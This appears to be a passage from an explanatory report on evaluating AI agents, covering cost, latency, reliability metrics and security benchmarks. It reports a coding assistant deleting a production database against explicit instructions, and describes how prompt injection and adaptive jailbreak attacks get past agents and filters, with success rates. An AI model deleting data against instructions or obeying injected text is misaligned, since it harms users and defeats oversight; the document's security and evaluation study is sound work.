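A company choosing an agent needs to know what it will pay, though defenders of accuracy-only reporting object that dollar costs go out of date. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Kapoor and colleagues accept that dollars are a poor measure for researchers comparing model designs, who need results that stay fixed and don't depend on a provider's economies of scale.

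They argue that substitutes for price can mislead such a company. Mistral, a French AI developer, promoted a model with a chart that used the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process each token, in place of cost. On that chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs. They also built a web page where readers can enter current prices and redraw the comparison of their HumanEval results. HAL lists the date of its prices, September 24, 2025. Some cost differences are too large for a price cut to matter much. If o3's price fell by 80%, its SciCode result would cost about $22, still 13 times the cost of the agent that ties with it.

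Benchmarks need to report both tokens and dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars, because its tokens were expensive. But a high token price doesn't always make an agent expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as the model it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It still tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, and its cost per task was about 60% of Fable's because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index.

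The token count also has to separate cached input from uncached input, because an agent resends much of the same history to the model at every step and providers charge less for text they have cached. For GPT-6 Astra, a million input tokens cost $1 if they all come from the cache and at least $10 if none do. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) therefore calculates cost from separate counts of uncached input, cached input and output. It notes that most earlier work on savings used the same price per token for every model. Artificial Analysis began reporting cached tokens in June 2026.

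### How long a task takes

Readers can update an old dollar cost with a new price list, but an old time measurement is harder to correct because latency depends on the provider's servers, the tools and the machine as well as the agent. HAL has no latency ranking because Kapoor and colleagues judged that their time data might not represent real use. Its evaluation harness runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and providers limit how many requests a customer can send. An agent held up by this limit looks slower than it would be for an ordinary user.

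Aggarwal and colleagues used a fixed set-up to make times comparable. Their clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes the time spent preparing the machine and grading the result. They also separate the agent's own time from the time the computer takes to carry out actions. When they ran the OSWorld test five times with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the average time was 89.5 seconds per task, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 seconds.

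An average can hide very slow runs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the median run time and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of runs finish. In one extreme case, when Kapoor and colleagues reran LATS with an older version of GPT-3.5, one HumanEval problem was still running after five hours, and they had to leave it out of their time and cost figures.

Tools can cause such delays even when the model responds quickly. *SPORK* (2026) measured how long agents waited for tools on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The median wait was 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. Agents spent 37% of their total time on BrowseComp waiting for tools, compared with 19% on GAIA, which also involves web searches, and 16% on a version of τ-bench with simulated delays. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found shares of 13% to 48%.

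Start-up time can matter as much. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, the model's reasoning took 40% to 45% of the total time, and starting the agent and its container took 31% to 48%. Aggarwal and colleagues would have excluded that start-up time. This suits a comparison of agents, but a customer who needs a new machine to start would wait longer than the times they report.

Speeding up one part of a task doesn't always make the whole task faster. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and desktop, which cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. Screenshots arrived before programs had finished responding, so the agent sometimes saw no result and spent time asking for another screenshot. More reasoning can also save time. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview moved from low to medium effort,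 it produced more than twice as many tokens but needed 33 steps instead of 56 because it repeated fewer failed actions. Its average time fell from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. Evaluators therefore need to measure total time directly, since neither token count nor connection speed reliably predicts it.

Developers have begun to publish such figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 15 minutes for Astra at high effort, with a score of 75.0%. They used 52 selected tasks and timed real runs, while OpenAI's times come from simulations. An agent's time in one set-up therefore can't be compared with another agent's time in a different set-up.

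### OSWorld-Human

Counting steps avoids some of these problems, because a busy server doesn't change how many steps an agent takes. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) sets out how a person would complete each of OSWorld's 369 tasks in as few steps as possible, with two versions for each task. In one, every click or keystroke command counts as a step. The other groups actions a person could carry out from the same view of the screen, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter.

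They first timed two agents on 39 tasks to see why they were slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task they estimate would take a person under 30 seconds. Model calls for planning and for checking the work took 87% of one agent's time and 97% of the other's. Later steps took longer than early ones because the agent sent the model a history of all its previous steps each time. In one failed task, an agent kept clicking on the wrong part of a browser window for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

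These shares don't hold for every desktop agent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined one that spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop. It also found that parts other than the language model took most of the time in five of ten applications.

A simple ratio of human steps to agent steps would favour an agent that fails quickly. Abhyankar and colleagues instead propose a Weighted Efficiency Score, which gives credit only for solved tasks:

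WES⁺ = average over all tasks of (r × human steps ÷ agent steps)

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ step limit)

Here r is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. If a person needs 4 steps and the agent solves the task in 10, that task contributes 0.4. The second line lowers the score of an agent that uses many steps before failing.

They applied WES to published runs of 16 agents. The best agent solved 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES was 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones. The ranking of the agents mostly stayed the same, with some exceptions. For example, InfantAgent solved more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO (35.0% compared with 23.7%) but had a lower WES with single actions (8.4% compared with 11.0%).

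The paper's best-known finding is that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those figures are the best agent's success rate divided by its two WES values. They don't directly measure extra steps, because WES also includes the penalty for failed tasks. Another weakness is that the penalty depends on each agent's own step limit. Two agents that both average 30 steps on failed tasks get multipliers of 0.4 and 0.7 if their limits are 50 and 100 steps, respectively. The agents tested are also old. Aggarwal and colleagues list current models that score between 78.7% and 86.1% on a revised version of OSWorld, above the human reference of 72.4%.

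### Tasks with deadlines

A benchmark can also make speed part of the task by failing agents that are too slow. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, sets a time limit for each task (*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, 2026). *AgentTime* (2026) removes such limits from 222 tasks taken from 18 benchmarks and tests whether agents can estimate and control how long they work.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, goes further by letting events happen while the agent is still thinking. It has 800 scenarios set in a simulated phone. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, says that time flows continuously in all of them. GPT-5 at high effort solved the most scenarios overall (42%) but failed the time-sensitive ones. Slow responses can cause such failures. *CoworkerBench* (2026) reports that one model's success rate on time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0.0%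 to 34.4% when the researchers removed the time it took to generate text.

That result also shows how much a score with real deadlines depends on the provider's speed on the day of the test. *CoworkerBench*, which places agents in a simulated office, uses a simulated clock instead. Each action takes a set amount of simulated time, and the working day ends whether or not the agent has finished. Researchers with slower machines can therefore get the same results, but a model that responds faster scores no higher for it. Gaia2's design suits a buyer who needs quick answers, provided the test uses the same model service the buyer would use.

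## The case for measuring reliability and robustness separately

Accuracy, average cost and average time describe an agent's performance across many tasks, but a customer with a single request needs the agent to do as well on that request as it usually does. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat this kind of reliability as a separate property, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that people who evaluate agents should too.

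US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and a nuclear reactor's protection system must respond the same way whenever a shutdown is needed. Good average performance is not enough in either case. Engineers in these fields also assess the chance of a failure separately from its consequences. Aviation regulators classify failures from minor to catastrophic and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A part that often fails harmlessly can therefore be more acceptable than one that almost never fails but brings down the aircraft when it does.

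Agents have already failed in ways that an average score would hide. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. A chatbot that New York City launched for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability tests could have exposed both problems before release, which is plausible, but they didn't test either product.

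Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which stops being valid when the model, prompt or tools change. They call average task success the least informative kind of data. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter. Their metrics can compare agents on a benchmark, but an airline couldn't use them to predict how many of its next 10,000 calls will go wrong.

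### Pass@k and pass^k

The simplest test of reliability is to run an agent on the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both are the same as accuracy. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table compares the steady agent, which always solves the same 60% of tasks, with the erratic agent, which has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Outcome consistency, in the last row, is one of the twelve metrics below.

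| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The erratic agent is the better choice when tests can pick out a working attempt from several, but the steady agent is better for tasks where the first attempt counts, such as issuing refunds.

Evaluators don't know an agent's true success rate p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs as the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

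Newer models' scores still fall sharply when they must succeed on every one of several attempts rather than just one, as the GPT-4o agent's did when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They reset the databases before each run so that one attempt couldn't affect the next.

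| Model | Accuracy | Tasks solved on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy, but Astra is much more consistent. About 80% of its successful runs came from tasks that it solved every time, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3. Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ each time.

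Astra was less consistent on other work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), it solved 44% of tasks on one attempt but only 13% on all eight attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest single-attempt accuracy of the 11 models tested, at 28%, but tied for third in the share of tasks solved all eight times, at 18%. Kimi K3 had an accuracy of 29% and solved no task all eight times. A buyer therefore needs repeated runs on tasks like their own.

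An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. When the researchers compared new runs with the recorded ones, each model's average score barely changed, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Scores that aren't pass or fail also vary between runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents compete in a simulated marketplace, differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores.

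Repeated runs can also show whether a better model solves more cases or solves the same cases more reliably. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root cause of a fault, running each case three times. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the gain was in reliability.

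Pass^k is noisy when a benchmark has few tasks. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9%. When the researchers drew random sets of ten positions, its pass^3 was zero in about half of them.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Their tests use 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

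They measure consistency by running each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allows it. This setting removes deliberate randomness from the model's choices, but results still vary, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers. Users who choose a higher temperature may get less consistent results.

Outcome consistency shows whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at the same task. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, then:

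outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the metric is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

The preprint used a different formula:

1 − sample variance ÷ (p̂ × (1 − p̂))

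The sample variance estimates how much results would vary beyond the observed runs. For five pass-or-fail runs with mixed results, it is always 1.25 times p̂ × (1 − p̂), so the formula gave −0.25 for every such task, and the software raised this to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times, and outcome consistency came out too low for any agent with mixed results.

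Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The researchers switched to the variance of the observed runs. That change alone would have left every mixed task at 0, so the new formula also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. The formula simplifies to (2p̂ − 1)².

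The corrected metric has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the number of runs, so scores are only comparable between agents with the same number of runs. The erratic agent's long-run score is 0.04, but it would average 0.23 with five runs and 0.09 with 20, because a small sample often makes an agent look more uniform than it is. Second, the score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with a 90% chance of solving every task would have a long-run score of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the erratic agent.

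Two further metrics compare the agent's steps between runs:

mix of actions = 1 − average difference between the proportions of each type of action

order of actions = 1 − average of (edits needed ÷ length of the longer run)

The difference in the first formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no actions in common. An edit in the second formula inserts, deletes or replaces one action. Suppose an agent handles a purchase by checking the stock and then charging the card, but on the next run charges the card first. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions and 0 for their sequence. The sequence matters if the second run stops halfway, because the customer may have paid for an item that is out of stock.

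The last consistency metric covers resources such as cost and time:

resource consistency = e^(−average of (standard deviation ÷ mean))

An agent scores about 0.61 if the standard deviations of its cost and time are each half the mean. The calculation uses only successful runs, so an agent doesn't look inconsistent just because it sometimes gives up early.

### Robustness

Robustness measures how well an agent copes when conditions change. All three of its metrics use the same formula:

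robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions (at most 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The tests cover ordinary changes and faults, and leave out deliberate attacks.

For the first metric, GPT-4o writes five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The new versions should mean the same as the original, but in one published example the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the new version asks for the population of Paris. This gives away part of the answer, so an agent could score well on rewording partly because some versions are easier.

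For the second metric, Rabanser and colleagues change the format of the tools and data but keep their meaning. An airline record might show a departure at 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00, and "flight_number" might become "flightNumber".

The third metric tests how an agent handles faults. Each tool or model call has a 20% chance of triggering one, most often a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent has made too many requests. But in the published pseudocode, the testing software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of faults would remain after all three retries, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of calls. If the real tests worked this way, they were much milder than the 20% rate suggests, and a high score is weak evidence that an agent can handle broken tools.

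A change in format can drastically reduce an agent's accuracy. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, tested the model Kimi-K2 in the coding agent OpenHands on 500 function-calling tasks. When they asked for output in XML, a text format that marks data with tags, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The model kept writing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, while identical calls worked in the more common JSON format. A benchmark that used only JSON would have missed this failure.

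Evaluators can also test rewording and repetition together. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups 544 simple prompts into families of four and runs each prompt four times. The top five language models answer correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but a family counts as reliable only if all 16 attempts succeed. If failures were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of the families. Such a test can still separate models with almost the same accuracy.

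### Predictability

An agent is easier to use safely if it can flag its probable failures, because a company can send those cases to a person. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its answer was correct. They use stated confidence because most customers can't inspect the internals of a commercial model.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The researchers put runs with similar confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

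calibration = 1 − weighted average of |accuracy − average confidence|

The weights are the group sizes. If an agent always states 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time, it scores 0.65.

Discrimination is the chance that an agent has higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means that its confidence is useless for telling successes from failures. A perfectly calibrated agent can still score 0.5. For example, if an agent solves 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, its confidence is right on average but doesn't show which answers to check.

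The third metric uses the Brier score, which rewards both qualities:

Brier metric = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In Princeton University's published scores, overall predictability equals the Brier metric for all 15 agents. This metric also depends on accuracy. An agent that solves 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, while one that solves 60% and always states 60% scores 0.76. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither reports lower confidence on the tasks it fails.

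### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules, and harm severity measures the damage done in the rest. GPT-4o checks each trajectory against a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. It grades each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

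harm severity score = 1 − average weight in tasks with a violation

risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

A language model does the grading, so its mistakes affect both metrics. Rabanser and colleagues list human checks of the safety results as future work.

They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster, as CLEAR's average does. Reporting safety separately helps, but the risk formula has a similar problem. If an agent deletes a company's database in one of 100 tasks and handles the rest perfectly, its risk is 0.01, the same as if it had committed four low-severity violations. Aviation regulators avoid this by setting a separate limit for catastrophic failures. Pan and colleagues would also measure how quickly people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and constrain the agent. Deleting a database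 is far less serious if a backup can restore it within a minute.

### Statistical tests of consistency

A low consistency score could come from chance or from a real effect of changed conditions. Raj and colleagues propose two tests to separate these. The first compares every pair of results for a task, including results from reworded versions, and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail results, a pair scores 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The test statistic is:

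T = √M × (U − 1) ÷ s

M is the number of tasks, U is the average similarity, and s is the standard deviation of similarity across tasks. If T is strongly negative, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent.

This test adds little, because a single mismatch already proves that an agent isn't perfectly consistent. A significant result therefore doesn't show how inconsistent the agent is. A more useful test would check whether similarity is below a level the user needs, such as 0.95.

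U is a helpful measure because its expected value, unlike that of the corrected outcome consistency formula, doesn't depend on the number of runs. The erratic agent would have an expected similarity of 0.52 with five runs or 50. That is equivalent to its long-run outcome consistency of 0.04 (2 × 0.52 − 1), so readers can't compare scores on the two scales directly.

The second test asks whether a change in conditions alters the agent's steps by more than its normal variation:

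difference = similarity within original runs + similarity within changed runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If the average similarity between runs is 0.8 both within each group and across groups, the difference is 0. If the similarity across groups is only 0.6, the difference is 0.4. An agent that varies a lot but is unaffected by the change will pass this test.

Raj and colleagues applied these measures to two agents on three benchmarks, running each prompt three times. In one test, the agents had to fetch a coding problem from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2 in OpenHands scored 0.93 for keeping a similar mix of actions but only 0.55 for keeping them in a similar order, and its accuracy was 25%. The change disrupted the order of the agent's actions more than the mix, but the scores don't prove that the different order caused the failures.

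### When variety is useful

One objection to these metrics is that an agent should sometimes vary its approach. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, and an agent that knows several ways to solve a problem may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest users leave out any metric that conflicts with their goals.

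The objection is strongest against the two metrics that compare steps, since two good solutions to a coding problem can use different steps. Removing both metrics has little effect on the overall results. When recalculated from Princeton University's published scores, no agent's reliability score changes by more than about 0.02, although the top three agents are only 0.02 apart.

Evaluators can also look at when in a task runs differ. Raj and colleagues recalculated their order scores with more weight on later steps. For a GPT-5-mini agent in the issue tracker test, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of the differences came early, when an agent is still gathering information. For Kimi-K2 on a set of data tasks, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.36, so its runs differed more near the end, when an agent should be settling on an answer.

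The objection is much weaker when applied to outcomes. Variety can help a programmer who can use tests to pick a working solution, and pass@k measures that benefit. There is no such benefit when an agent grants one of two identical refund requests and denies the other.

### The choice of weights

Another objection is that an overall reliability score depends on how its parts are weighted, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective. Their published totals weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally, and other weights would produce different winners. The first-place agent has the highest predictability, the second-place agent has the highest consistency, and the seventh-place agent has the highest robustness. The seventh-place agent solves only 50.3% of tasks, but it loses very little accuracy when conditions change.

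Accuracy scores also depend on weights, since τ-bench's combined score changes with whether each domain or each task counts equally. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between overall reliability scores, but not to stop measuring reliability. A company can ignore the overall score and set its own minimum for each quality, such as requiring a refund agent to be consistent and a research assistant to report low confidence when it is probably wrong.

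## The case for testing security and privacy together with usefulness

Security tests measure how an agent responds when someone deliberately tries to turn it against its user, while robustness tests cover accidents such as typos and broken tools. Privacy tests measure whether the agent sends personal information where it shouldn't go. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on both security and privacy tests, so evaluators need to run them while the agent does useful work.

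A safeguard can cause a milder version of the same problem. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, point out that an overly restrictive defence can look secure only because the agent has stopped doing useful work.

### How prompt injection works

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email or web page the agent opens all reach its model as text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material the agent should only read. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email, a product review or a code comment and hope the agent follows them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse".

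An attacker can expose a user's data without talking to the agent or breaking into the user's account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed. A specially written email could have exposed sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

Ignoring every instruction in outside material would stop these attacks but also make the agent less useful. A user may want it to follow the steps in a colleague's email or the set-up guide for a piece of software. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores them all would do badly.

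### AgentDojo's three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark for prompt injection, scores security and usefulness side by side. It simulates an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 of the 629 pairs. A later version has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

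In each pair, the attacker's text appears somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, one program checks whether the agent solved the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the grader because an attack that fools the agent might fool the grader too.

The benchmark reports three measures:

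- usefulness without attack = user tasks solved ÷ all user tasks, with no attack present
- usefulness under attack = pairs in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects ÷ all pairs
- attack success rate = pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all pairs

An agent's usefulness when it is not under attack is its ordinary accuracy. The table shows three invented agents on a small benchmark that pairs each of 10 user tasks with each of 5 attacker goals, making 50 pairs.

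| Agent | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| B | 8 of 10 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| C (refuses everything) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Agents A and B would tie on an accuracy leaderboard, although B obeys the attacker ten times as often. A leaderboard of attack success rates alone would rank C first.

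Usefulness under attack also covers cases in which the agent completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Agent A did neither in 12 pairs, and agent B in 10. This can happen when an agent notices an attack and stops working. If an agent stopped at every suspicious message, its attack success rate would be zero, but anyone able to send it an email could keep it from doing its work.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to complete that task even when the injection had worked. AgentDojo can therefore give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

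The models in the 2024 paper are out of date, but its tests still show that defences can lower or raise usefulness, so evaluators have to measure it. In one defence, the agent chose its tools before reading any outside material. An agent asked to summarize emails would pick only the tool for reading them, so a hidden instruction couldn't make it send one. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the pairs of task and attack. Another defence scanned everything the tools returned for signs of an attack, and its false alarms greatly reduced usefulness. Some defences, such as repeating the user's request after every tool call, raised usefulness when there was no attack, perhaps because they drew the model's attention back to the request.

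### Agent Security Bench, AgentHarm and public competitions

Another security test, Agent Security Bench, covers attacks on an agent's prompts, tools and memory, and defences against them, according to *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Attacks on memory matter because a false record planted during one task could affect a later one.

AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses openly malicious requests from its user. The requests take several steps to carry out and cover areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An agent could do well on this test and badly on AgentDojo, because refusing a malicious user is a different skill from noticing that an email contains instructions the user never gave.

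Evaluators also have to look at refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Anthropic reports both in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

Public red-teaming competitions invite people to attack agents and pay those who succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer and using other tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply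 hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with Opus 4.5's low rate, participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in real use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns. Several AI developers sponsored the competition and some of their staff co-wrote the paper, but the organizers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism less likely. A bigger limitation is that the success rate counts only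 attacks, so an agent that refused everything would have ranked first.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and gives every agent the same test. But developers can train a model or build a filter to recognize those particular attacks, and a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

*AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts AgentDojo's attacks to the agent under test, shows how large the difference can be. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defense. Adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injection, lowered that rate to 0.0%, but the adapted attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of banking cases. The filter also cut usefulness without attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent lost almost two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise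 solve. An evaluator who used only the fixed attack and didn't measure usefulness would have reported perfect security and missed both problems.

An attack's chance of success also depends on how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. When *AutoDojo* attacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks succeeded where the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% where the request was fully specified. A benchmark with only precise requests may therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with users who delegate more.

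Published defences have failed in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a strong model look immune if the attacks were collected only from weak models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%.

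The team published 95 of the attacks that had worked on Qwen, choosing ones that failed on every closed model. This avoids giving criminals a working set of attacks, but anyone who tests those closed models with only the public attacks should expect a success rate close to zero. The team offers to run the full set on request.

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested two leading models with harmful requests disguised in fixed ways, such as codes and role-play. At most 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 attempts on each model worked. Almost all the successful jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites.

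### Attempts, safeguards and the latest figures

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula for pass@k, which gives the chance that at least one of k attempts works, would predict 38% with ten and 99% with 100. One likely reason the actual rates are lower is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, however many attempts are made. Evaluators therefore have to test repeated attempts, because they can't reliably calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one.

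The table gives results for newer models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The others come from a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
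| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The results for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single security score would mean very little. The software around the model and the kind of work it does both affect the result, so one of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections for tests by outside experts, adaptive attacks on different kinds of agent, and a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses.

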